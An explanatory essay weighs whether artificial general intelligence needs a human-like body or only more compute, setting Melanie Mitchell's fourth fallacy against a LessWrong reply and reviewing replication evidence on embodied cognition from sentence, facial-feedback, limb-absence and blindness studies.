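# Does artificial general intelligence need a human-like body, or only more compute?

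## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Theories of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the body and its interaction with the world, not only on the brain. If these theories are right about people, an AGI might also need a body, perhaps a human-like one. The dispute is about whether it does, or whether a computer without a body could reach the same range of abilities through more computation.

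Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about the body's role in thinking, but an exchange in 2021 framed the question in terms of computing power. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) listed four fallacies that in her view make people overconfident about AI. The last is that "intelligence is all in the brain". A reader then posted *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a major topic. The reviewer accepted that bodies play a part in human thought, but concluded that a machine could make up for lacking one with somewhat more computing power.

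### What counts as AGI, and how researchers measure computing power

Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical tasks count. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten equally weighted abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a similar definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the grounds that a standard covering only cognitive tasks seems to exclude physical ones such as locomotion, and so is not general.

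If the definition of AGI includes physical tasks such as walking and cooking, an AGI needs some kind of body, and the main question left is which kind. It is harder to say whether a system needs a body for mainly mental tasks, such as planning a journey or proving a theorem. Even describing a body as actuators and sensors is not quite neutral, since supporters of embodied cognition think a body is more than that.

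Most current AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Running the network means using the finished weights to turn a new input into an output. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the amount of calculation a system has available or uses, either in training or in running.

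Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) a machine does each second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would match the human brain. Working mainly from the signals that brain cells send one another, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second, is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given "the right software, which may be very hard to create". He put a $10,000 graphics chip of the time at up to 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17. His estimate is for running such a system, and he warned that training one is a substantial further challenge.

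### Mitchell's fourth fallacy

Mitchell criticises the information-processing model of mind, which arose in psychology in the mid-twentieth century. In this model, the mind is a kind of computer, and the body matters only for taking in perceptions and producing behaviour. She finds the same assumption in almost all AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, made it explicit when they proposed that a physical symbol system, which is much like a digital computer, has everything needed for general intelligent action. Later researchers replaced symbols with neural networks but kept the assumption. Mitchell compares these networks to the philosopher's brain in a vat because they take in data passively and send out instructions without acting on the world through a body. She makes an exception for robots and self-driving cars, though in 2021 she thought their physical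 interactions were quite limited.

If intelligence sits wholly in the brain, a machine with the brain's computing capacity lacks only the right program. Mitchell quotes Carlsmith's estimate, including its condition, as an example of this reasoning and adds, "No body needed!" Her second example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who predicted that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources, meaning trillions of connections. The largest networks then had billions, but he was sure that hardware engineers would close the gap.

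She briefly cites evidence against this picture from several disciplines. Neuroscientists have found rich links between the brain structures that control cognition and those that control sensing and movement, and some hold that abstract thinking uses the brain's body-based maps. She quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." She also draws on a claim from cognitive psychology and linguistics that many abstract concepts, if not all, rest on physical models drawn from the body. These models appear in everyday metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea.

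The paper only mentions developmental psychology, but she relied on it more in a talk she gave in March 2021, which Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. She argued that human learning depends deeply on interaction with the world, and that it is a mistake to expect machine learning to extract common sense from data without much interaction of this kind. According to the summary, her point is that the brain's work is hard to understand apart from its body and surroundings, not that something "over and above the brain" produces intelligence.

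Mitchell makes a related argument about emotion, which is part of the fourth fallacy in her paper and a separate fifth fallacy in her talk. She takes the research to show that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and cultural biases, even though these seem to obstruct clear thought. She doubts that anyone could remove them and keep the intelligence. She therefore distrusts thought experiments in which a superintelligent machine without human-like common sense turns the Earth's resources into paperclips.

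Mitchell does not state flatly that an AGI must have a body. She concludes that people who predict human-level AI have misjudged what intelligence is, and that the field needs a scientific understanding of it in place of what she likens to alchemy. In steps, with the evidence that would count against each, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. Experiments on embodied cognition that fail when other researchers repeat them would weaken this premise, and so would people with very different bodies who turn out to share the same concepts.
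2. The dependence runs too deep to undo, so that general intelligence would not survive the removal of its bodily and emotional parts. People who lost most of their sensation or movement and still reasoned well would be evidence against it.
3. General intelligence in a machine would have to work the same way. Mitchell hardly argues for this step. A footnote offers a narrower reason, that machines meant to work among people need the same basic knowledge of the world that people have. A machine that reached human abilities by a different route would break the premise.
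4. Systems that take in data passively do not get what a body provides. Models that had learned from text and video alone how objects behave would count against this.

If all four claims hold, a computer with the brain's FLOP/s would still lack something it needs, and progress towards AGI calls for a better science of how body and intelligence are related.

### The reply on LessWrong

The reviewer liked much of the paper, especially its history of AI, but thought the fourth fallacy was its weakest part. The reviewer finds embodied cognition reasonable but disagrees about what it implies. For example, a person doing geometry may reason about space so intensely that their eyes, arms and hands join in, which adds to the brain's computing power. In the reviewer's view, this means only that matching a human might take "a bit more than 10^15 FLOP/s", and an extra factor of 2, 10 or 100 would make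 no difference in the long run. When challenged in the comments, the reviewer called these factors a rough upper bound, generous to the other side. A factor of 100 would bring the total to 10^17 FLOP/s, less than the Fugaku supercomputer could already do in 2020.

The reviewer cites *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) for support. *The Bitter Lesson* claims that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. A general method is a procedure, such as search or learning, that is not specific to one subject. The alternative is hard-coded insight, which is human knowledge of a subject that designers write into a system instead of letting the system learn it. The reviewer reads Mitchell as saying that nobody can make progress on AGI without first knowing the precise mechanisms of human intelligence, and takes the record of AI to show that researchers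 can make progress without that knowledge.

The reviewer is harsher on emotion, and accuses Mitchell of a "special sauce" argument, which credits human thought with some ingredient that machines lack. People may reason with the help of biases and feelings, but it doesn't follow that an AGI must. And if biases and cultural knowledge do turn out to be necessary, machines that learn from human data pick them up by default, as researchers who try to remove such biases know.

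The main argument also comes apart into premises:

1. The body does part of the work of human thinking. The reviewer grants this for the sake of argument. Physiological evidence against it would only help the conclusion, since a machine would then have less to replace.
2. That work is computation, and a computer can do it in the body's place. Evidence that the body supplies something of another kind, for instance experience that a learner cannot get otherwise, would break this premise.
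3. The work comes to no more than about 100 times the brain's own. The premise fails if a faithful model of what the body contributes turns out to need far more calculation than that.
4. A factor of this size stops mattering as compute grows. One hundred is between six and seven doublings, so much depends on how quickly compute doubles, and on whether the factor also multiplies the much larger bill for training.
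5. General methods with enough compute overtake hard-coded insight, so designers need no detailed theory of embodiment. Fields where scaling stalled until someone built in human knowledge would count against this. The premise would also lose its relevance if a body is not hard-coded insight in the first place.

If the premises hold, embodied cognition implies at most that an AGI without a body would need more compute.

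### Three readings of embodiment

Mitchell and the reviewer mean different things by the body's role. Such differences arise easily in this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes it as a research programme whose only clear defining feature is the conviction that traditional cognitive science has underrated the body. Three readings of the body's role matter for the question of AGI.

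The body can be seen as extra computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Robert Wilson's example of someone multiplying two large numbers with pencil and paper. Some steps happen outside the head, but the calculation is the same. Hands and eyes could take over steps in a similar way. Lawrence Shapiro, another philosopher in the field, has pointed out that this is awkward for his colleagues, because computation does not depend on any particular hardware. If bodies matter only for the computing they do, then bodies as such do not matter. The reviewer's argument relies on much the same idea.

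A body can also be seen as a source of experience to learn from. A child with a set of blocks can push one, leave another alone, and see what changes. A commenter under the LessWrong review argued that the ability to run clean experiments like this is the real reason a developing intelligence would need a body. More FLOP/s alone will not help a learner that never had this experience, unless a computer can generate it in simulation. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence needs grounding, the link between a symbol or internal state and the thing outside the system that it stands for. A body provides grounding, but they argue that a system can also get it in other ways.

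The most demanding reading treats the body as part of the system that thinks, not just an outside influence on it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this position. It describes perception as a mastery of how sensations change as one moves, and argues that nobody can specify those changes without reference to a particular body. It criticizes present robotics because engineers mostly use the body as an interface for carrying out plans the software has already computed. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how many FLOP/s the body adds, because the body is not performing a share of some larger computation.

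Carlsmith's estimate helps distinguish the readings because it consists of a number and a condition about software. If the body is extra computation, the number must be higher. If the body is a source of experience, the number may be correct, and the difficulty is in meeting the condition, since developers use training to obtain software they could not write by hand, and training needs data. If the body is a constituent part of thought, the estimate omits part of thought from the start.

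The reviewer's main argument answers only the claim that the body adds computation. From the geometry example onwards, it treats the body's contribution as an amount of computation and does not address whether a system can acquire common sense without acting on the world. The remark that machines learn biases from human data comes closest to addressing this, but it concerns culture, not perception or movement. Mitchell never suggests that the body adds FLOP/s. Her points about the brain in a vat and how children learn are about experience. She also quotes a definition from the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer in which conceptual knowledge itself depends on the body. Together with Mitchell's remarks on emotion, this definition comes close to treating the body as part of thought itself.

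Other readers in 2021 engaged with more of her case. In an Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Eevee🔹 (2021) objected that an AGI need not resemble the human mind, and that embodied cognition shows at most that people would find it harder to create a mind without a body. Commenting on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". He wrote that CLIP, a model that handles images and text together, already qualifies if the term means that concepts draw on more than one sense, and that software agents that learn by trial and error qualify if it means that thought is linked to perception and action. Neither has anything like a human body, so the strength of his reply depends on how much of a body the theory requires.

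In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether general intelligence requires a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. Its reasons are that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that human abilities are continuous with those of other animals. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that human concepts rest on sensing and movement, but holds that the stronger claim that machines need bodies goes beyond the available evidence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also allows that large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggests that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. If AGI is defined by performance, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, a simulation that passes every test is an AGI. Defending the hypothesis under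 that definition requires naming a task that systems without bodies will keep failing.

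## What does research on embodied human cognition show?

Mitchell's first two premises, that human thinking depends on the body and that this dependence is too deep to undo, correspond roughly to a weak and a strong claim in psychology. The weak claim is that the systems people use for sensing, moving and feeling take part in thought or influence it, and the strong claim is that thought cannot occur without them. These systems could help with thought without being necessary for it, just as watching a speaker's lips makes speech easier to follow in a noisy room, though people can also understand a voice on the telephone.

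### What would tell the two claims apart

Many embodied theories hold that people think partly by simulation, that is, by reusing the brain processes that serve perception and movement. On this view, a person who understands the word "kick" partly runs the processes that would control a kick. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) sets out three possibilities. Simulation may be necessary, so that someone unable to simulate could not handle the concept at all. It may be unnecessary but useful, so that people do worse when something disrupts it. Or it may be a by-product that makes no difference to thinking.

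Brain imaging cannot distinguish between these three possibilities. Researchers broadly agree that brain areas for movement and vision often become active when people process words for actions and visible objects, but this is consistent with all three. For example, a person might recognise a smile by sight alone and only then begin to smile in response, and a scanner would still detect activity in the motor system.

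Many reaction-time experiments have a similar weakness. After reading that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, people recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. This could be because they formed a mental image of the bird, or because they know that flying eagles spread their wings, which a mind that stored only abstract facts could also know. Ostarek and Bottini argue that many results cited in favour of embodied theories are equally compatible with rival theories.

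Two other kinds of study are more informative. In one, researchers disrupt a sensory or motor system while someone is thinking. If performance drops, the system was contributing, though the person might have managed without it. In the other, researchers study people who have never had a certain bodily experience. For example, a single person born without hands who has a normal understanding of what hands do would be enough to refute the claim that everyone needs experience of using hands to understand what they do. A scan of a typical brain can't test that claim, because it doesn't show what the person could still do if the active area stopped working.

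### Sentences about movement

In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect, which became one of the best-known results in the field. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body to press a button. Some sentences described a movement towards the participant, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed the pen to Art". In the first experiment, 35 people answered 155 milliseconds faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described, against an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. The usual explanation was that understanding the sentence sets off an internal simulation of the action, which prepares the hand to move in the same direction and hinders it from moving in the other.

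Both men later joined a much larger test of the effect, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021). Eighteen laboratories used an adapted version of the task. Before seeing any data, the team published its method and stated which results would count as a success. An effect above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier literature, and one below 50 would be too small to matter to the theory. The laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278, after excluding left-handers, people who made many errors and non-native speakers whose English was too weak.

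None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. Participants held down a central key while they listened to a sentence and released it to answer. Earlier studies had usually found the effect in the time before release. Among native English speakers, this time averaged 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched. Given the uncertainty around this result, the average effect could be only about half a percent in either direction.

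Morey and colleagues say that their result undermines confidence in behavioural studies of this type, but has no clear implications for brain imaging or for experiments with quite different methods. They tested only one version of the task, but other experiments also count against the effect. Papesh had earlier failed to produce it in eight of nine experiments. *On the nature of action-sentence compatibility effects* (2024) again found no robust effect, and suggests that some of the past successes have explanations that do not involve simulation.

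### Smiling with a pen in the mouth

The other famous experiment concerns emotion, which Mitchell counts as part of embodied intelligence. In 1988 Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked people to hold a pen in their mouth while rating how funny some cartoons were. Holding it between the teeth pulls the face into something like a smile, and holding it with the lips produces a pout. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people with injuries manage everyday tasks. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average rating was 5.14 with the pen between the teeth and 4.32 with it between the lips. Participants presumably did not know they were smiling, so they could not simply have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also tests the body more directly than the sentence task, because the supposed influence comes from the face and not only from motor areas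 in the brain.

Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the study in 17 laboratories with a protocol agreed in advance. The original study found a difference of 0.82 points, while the replication found 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction and eight in the opposite direction, about what chance would produce. The analysis covered 1,894 people, according to *Kinds of Replication*, an article on what counts as repeating a study.

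Strack objected that the replication, unlike the original study, had filmed participants to check that they held the pen correctly, and he suggested that the camera made the effect disappear. People who feel watched may attend to how they look and lose touch with what they feel. Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018), in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, tested this idea and found the effect in people without a camera but not in people in front of one. However, Azaad (2026), in *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value*, points out that the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant. An effect can easily reach significance in one group and miss it in another by chance, so only the comparison between the groups tests whether the camera made a difference.

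A later project, reported in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022), brought together supporters and critics of the idea that facial expressions affect feelings, including Strack. It collected data from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Because of the pandemic, they took part online, and no camera filmed them. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, others moved particular facial muscles on instruction, and a third group used the pen. Everyone also posed a neutral expression for comparison. Copying the smile raised reported happiness by 0.49 points, about 8% of the scale, and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. The rise with the pen was 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

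The main analysis used only 1,504 of these people. The researchers left out almost half of all participants, who had shown some awareness of what the study was about, so a wish to please is an unlikely explanation for the result. Deliberately smiling seems to make people slightly happier. It is less clear why the pen fails. It may not produce a natural enough smile, or people may have to know that they are smiling. In the second case, the feeling may depend on how people interpret their own face as well as on signals from its muscles.

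Some evidence from the pen method still supports facial feedback. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, participants with the pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively than those with the pen between their lips, though the pen made no difference to ratings of neutral or angry faces. These ratings measure how people perceive faces, not how amused or happy they feel, and no one has tested this effect on the scale of the two large projects.

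### Estimating replicability without repeating the studies

Few findings in this field have received such large replications. For the rest, researchers can use a method called z-curve to estimate from the published statistics how many would replicate. Azaad applied it to studies of posture and motivation, which typically report that leaning forward strengthens a person's drive to approach something and leaning back weakens it.

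A z-score measures how far a result is from what we would expect by chance alone. By convention, a result is significant if its z-score is above 1.96. If researchers repeat a study exactly, the scores will vary around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. That average depends on the size of the effect and the number of participants. Half of the repeats will reach significance if the average is 1.96, and about 80% will if it is 2.8. A set of good studies of real effects should therefore contain many scores of 3 or more. If most scores are just above 1.96, the published results are probably due in large part to small samples, luck and selective reporting.

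The z-curve method estimates what share of a literature's significant results would be significant again if the same studies were repeated with the same number of people. It treats the results' scores as coming from a mixture of studies with different chances of a significant result, and finds the mixture that fits the scores best. Azaad applied the method to 51 significant results from 18 articles and estimated that 21% would replicate, with a confidence interval from 13% to 25%. A few bad studies don't explain the low estimate, because it rose only to around 50% when Azaad replaced half of the results with simulated ones from studies with an 80% chance of a significant result.

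A close reading of the articles suggests why the figure is so low. In one experiment, sitting upright instead of reclining changed a pattern of brain activity that the researchers took as a sign of motivation, but did not change how angry participants said they felt. The researchers counted this as support. Other teams measured the same brain signal at several places on the scalp and accepted an effect at any of them, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

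Posture may still have real effects despite the low z-curve estimate. As Azaad notes, they may be too small for these studies to detect reliably, or a few sound findings may be mixed in with many unsound ones. The estimate also doesn't apply to embodied cognition in general. A separate z-curve analysis showed stronger evidence that people associate the side of their dominant hand with good things.

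### Disrupting the senses while people think

The weak claim has better support from experiments that interfere with perception. In one that Ostarek and Bottini review, 205 people judged whether words referred to living things while doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things that people have more visual experience of. In a parallel experiment with 198 people, hand movements interfered more with words for things that people have more experience handling. In another study, flickering visual patterns made people worse at confirming that a table is round but not that it is furniture, whereas a general distraction should have affected both answers.

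These results are hard to explain if the visual system is idle during thought, but most involve single words, and adding visual noise to the eagle experiment did not reliably reduce the advantage of the matching picture. Results for movement are less consistent than those for vision. For example, tapping a hand or foot did not affect how people processed verbs for hand and foot actions when they only had to tell words from non-words.

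Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, raise a further problem for studies of movement. Moving a limb also activates parts of the visual cortex that help people perceive that limb, so a hand movement that disturbs the recognition of actions may do so through the visual cortex. All these experiments concern systems inside the brain. They show that thinking about a table draws on visual processes, but they don't show that it needs signals from the eyes at the time.

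### People born without hands

Interfering with a system can show that it helps, but not that people need it. Studies of people who have never had the relevant experience provide stronger evidence on that question.

In one widely used task, people see a drawing of a hand at some angle and decide whether it is a left or a right hand. They take longer when the position would be awkward for their own hand, so many psychologists concluded that people solve the task by imagining their own hand moving into place. Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, gave the task to DC, a 51-year-old man born without upper limbs, who had never felt a phantom limb. He was right 97% of the time and took 1,237 milliseconds on average, compared with 91% and 1,277 milliseconds for seven men with hands. Awkward positions slowed him much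 as they slowed the other men. This slowing can therefore occur in someone who has no hand movements to imagine, perhaps because the visual system itself learns how hands can bend.

However, a larger study, *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020), compared 17 people born with one hand, 16 people who had lost a hand and 21 people with two. Those born with one hand were slower than the two-handed group to judge pictures of hands in difficult postures, and made more errors on pictures of the hand they did have. Amputees performed much like people with two hands. Many amputees can still feel themselves moving the missing hand, and those who could move this phantom hand more quickly also tended to judge the pictures more quickly. The researchers conclude that controlling one's own hands contributes to these judgements. The study does not show that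 such control is required, since people born with one hand could still do the task.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza reached a similar conclusion about recognising actions, revising their earlier view. They tested eight people born without upper limbs, or with severely shortened ones, and 27 people with typical limbs. In the first experiment, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, and participants saw clips that grew longer at each step until they could name the action. Those without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps and the others 4.7, so never having performed the actions did not put them at a disadvantage.

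The second experiment made the task harder by reducing the actor to 12 moving dots at the main joints. Participants saw 20 actions that depended on the arms, such as fishing, and 20 that did not, such as walking backwards. The seven people who had legs but not typical arms recognised a median of 10 arm actions and 18 of the others, compared with 14 and 17 for people with typical limbs. The eighth participant, who also lacked legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. The dots caused the difficulty, since almost everyone recognised all 20 arm actions when the researchers showed them as ordinary videos.

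In an earlier study with only five of these people, two did slightly better on arm actions than on other actions, relative to the comparison group. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded then that vision alone was enough even under extreme conditions. They now think that people recognise familiar actions by sight when they can see them clearly, and that silently imitating a movement helps when they can't. Imitation might, for instance, keep an unclear movement in memory long enough for the observer to identify it.

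The group is small and varied. Three members had no upper limbs, while one had working hands attached just below the shoulders, so not all the normal results come from people with no experience of hands. The deficit with the dots is an average, and individual results may differ widely.

### People who cannot move their faces

Some theorists have held that people can recognise a facial expression quickly and accurately only by covertly imitating it. Researchers can test this in people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth, usually completely. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, studied 11 people with the syndrome and 25 highly educated young adults without it. They chose five difficult tests, partly because supporters of the imitation theory had said such tasks should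 require imitation.

Two of the 11 participants performed normally on all five tests. To meet this strict criterion, they had to score no lower than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average on each test, after the researchers had removed unusually poor performers from that group. The two were no worse at recognising expressions than at identifying faces or hearing emotion in a voice, and they tended to confuse the same expressions as everyone else. Their paralysis was not total, but they could move their mouths and eyelids only very slightly, and these movements were much too slight to imitate fear or disgust.

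The other nine fell short on at least one test, but their poor scores may have causes other than being unable to imitate expressions, because Moebius syndrome often affects vision and other abilities too. In an earlier study by Bate and colleagues, five of six people with the syndrome had trouble recognising expressions, and the same five had trouble recognising faces or had problems with basic vision and object recognition. The sixth had none of these problems and recognised expressions about as well as the average person. A normal score by someone who cannot imitate expressions is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that imitation is necessary than a poor score is for it.

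### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth can learn a lot about sight without having it. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reviews a finding by Bedny and colleagues that blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgements of how similar in meaning words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. But this does not settle whether understanding these words requires simulating sensory experience. The judgements depended mostly on how intense and how steady the thing described is, and Ostarek and Bottini point out that blind people know loud and soft or steady and wavering sounds. They might therefore understand "sparkle" through hearing.

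Colour is a stricter test because people can perceive it only by sight. At least some people blind from birth know which colours resemble each other, and their similarity ratings, when mapped, form the same colour wheel as those of sighted people. Blind people also understand that some kinds of thing, such as lemons, tend to share a colour, while others, such as cars, can be any colour.

Blind people's knowledge of particular colours is patchier. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, all but a few blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that they did not seem to use colour when sorting the items into groups. Blind and sighted people differ more in what they know about animals. Kim and colleagues found that both groups rank elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only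 sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind participants also did not seem to know the typical colours of animals. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* is a preregistered study in which participants mimed concepts and listed their features. Blind and sighted participants again shared much of their knowledge but differed in the details, most of all for animals.

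Blind people may be able to form the concepts despite these gaps. They have to learn the colours of animals from what others tell them, and sighted people's conversation is an unreliable guide. The colour of an animal also rarely matters to someone who cannot see it, whereas the colour of a banana indicates whether it is ripe or rotten.

Blind people might still understand colour through private comparisons with their other senses, like the blind man John Locke described, who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Brain imaging offers some evidence on this, though it cannot establish what people need. When sighted people compare colours, activity in a visual area reflects how similar the colours are. In blind people, the corresponding activity appears in areas associated with language and abstract knowledge, not in those for hearing or touch. Ostarek and Bottini think this finding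 and the normal performance of some blind people are reasonable grounds for rejecting the view that simulation is strictly necessary. They acknowledge that the imaging evidence is correlational and may miss differences between individuals.

### These people still have bodies

The people in these studies each lacked one kind of bodily experience but had others. DC had seen other people's hands all his life and had fingers on a short right arm. People with facial paralysis feel emotions and hear them in voices. Blind people touch, hear and move, and learned about colour from speakers who could see. The studies therefore show that understanding hand actions, expressions or colours doesn't always require having the matching experience oneself, but they can't rule out that understanding requires some bodily experience, because nobody has grown up without any.

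Alternatively, a brain that develops without arms or sight may acquire the same ability in an unusual way, even if most people depend on the usual one. Studying adults who lose an ability can help test this because their brains have less time and capacity to reorganise. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe J.R., whose brain disease gradually damaged the areas that control movement. Over three years he had increasing difficulty performing actions, but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

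Evidence from people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, is mixed. Many studies have found that they also have trouble with words for actions. However, the disease can affect much more than the motor system, and many of the studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in other ways besides their link to action. A more recent study with carefully matched language and a plan registered in advance found no such problem. Overall, this evidence does not show that recognising actions requires an intact ability to perform them, though the motor system may still help.

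### How defenders of embodied theories respond

Some defenders blame the way the replications were run. In the literature on motivation, Harmon-Jones and colleagues' guidelines for repeating such studies include considering the laboratory's surroundings and participants' state of mind when they arrive. Such details could matter in principle, but as Azaad replies, the original articles did not report most of them, and the theory does not specify which conditions the effects require. If any unrecorded detail can explain away a failure, no failure can count against the theory. Strack's objection about the camera was better in this respect because it implied a prediction that other researchers could test.

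A more ambitious response is to repair the theories themselves. In *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) examine grounded cognition, the part of the field that studies how concepts get their meaning from experience. They think its two leading theories make many specific assumptions that the evidence cannot yet justify, so researchers use the same terms for different things and run experiments that do not build on one another. One theory holds that the mind stores fragments of perception and recombines them whenever it uses a concept. The other, a version of the claim about metaphor that Mitchell cites, holds that abstract concepts derive from a small set of physical patterns, such as containment or balance.

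Friedrich and colleagues propose a remedy they call the minimalist account, which keeps only two ideas. The first is that people represent a concept by reactivating mental states they had when they experienced it. The second is that they represent abstract concepts by borrowing from concrete ones. Later research would add everything else in small steps, as physicists did when they refined the model of the atom. Friedrich and colleagues accept that even these two ideas may prove wrong, and would count that discovery as progress.

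This proposal could make future experiments more informative, but it does not resolve the problem of the failed replications. Friedrich and colleagues say they do not weigh the evidence for or against any theory. They report that the most widely accepted position today is a hybrid, in which people represent concepts partly through the senses, movement and emotion and partly in an abstract format. This position can explain why blind people can know about colour and why DC can judge hands, but it gives up the claim that every concept consists of bodily experience.

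Defenders of embodied cognition have a stronger argument when they point out that their case never depended on a few famous experiments. The interference studies are large, and their effects vary with experience as embodied theories predict. The results for the moving dots came from researchers who had previously argued that vision was enough.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

The weak claim is well supported for perception, at least when a task requires knowing how something looks. The evidence for movement is weaker and suggests that it plays a supplementary role, which matters most when information is poor. Evidence that posture or a covertly induced smile affects thought and feeling is weaker still, although smiling on purpose has a small effect on mood.

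The strong claim has failed wherever researchers could test whether a particular ability requires the experience that supposedly underlies it. The studies leave open the broader idea that a human mind needs a body of some kind to develop. No experiment on people can remove the whole body, so Mitchell's second premise, that general intelligence would not survive that loss, goes well beyond what these studies can establish. Her first premise is sound if "depends on" means that the brain's systems for perception and action contribute to thought, and that people who lack an experience may know less about some of its details.

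## If human thought depends on the body, must an AGI have one?

Even if the strong claim about people were true and no human could think without a body, a machine might still be able to. To conclude that an AGI needs a body, one must also assume that any general intelligence depends on whatever human intelligence depends on. Mitchell hardly defends this assumption.

### The missing premise

A machine doesn't always need a body to do something that humans need one to do. People read with their eyes or fingertips, and they can write only by moving some part of the body. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that today's AI systems can take in and produce text directly.

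A supporter of embodiment could answer that moving the hand is not the intelligent part of writing, or that machines learned to write from texts by people with bodies. Both answers are reasonable, but they change the claim. Under the first, someone still has to show which other bodily parts of human thinking are essential, and why. The second implies that bodies are necessary somewhere in a system's history, but perhaps not in the system itself.

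An AGI would need a body if every general intelligence faced some problem that only a body could solve. *What General Intelligence Requires* applies a similar test, counting a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short in some significant class of domains. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so the test is meant to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have. Embodiment is one of the 23 properties the paper lists as requirements. Yet the paper finds the strong claim that an AGI must have a body unproven, and defends only the moderate claim that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot.

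The moderate claim is too weak to justify including embodiment on the list. Even if language cannot provide a certain structure, a system might get it from video or a simulator, or do well enough without it. The paper also notes that scarce food and energy shaped human thought, but leaves open whether a machine that never faced such scarcity lacks something essential or is "merely a different kind of intelligence".

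Supporters of embodiment have offered several reasons for thinking that machines would need what people need.

### Every agreed example has a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, from an August 2025 workshop, calls humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may be crucial to general intelligence. But an existence proof shows only that intelligence with a body is possible, and cannot rule out intelligence without one. Every agreed example of an intelligent agent is also made of living cells, yet hardly anyone concludes that an AGI must be.

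The examples are also weak evidence because evolution works on organisms that find food and reproduce. It could only have produced minds with bodies, even if minds without bodies are possible, so we would see the same examples whether or not a body is necessary. The workshop report makes its conclusion easier to reach by describing intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which makes a body necessary almost by definition.

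The report's point about continuity is stronger. If human reasoning grew out of the skills that octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees use to control their bodies, it may still depend on those skills. However, this concerns how reasoning evolved, which happened before there was any human writing to learn from. A machine that learns from a large collection of human writing might not have to develop those skills first.

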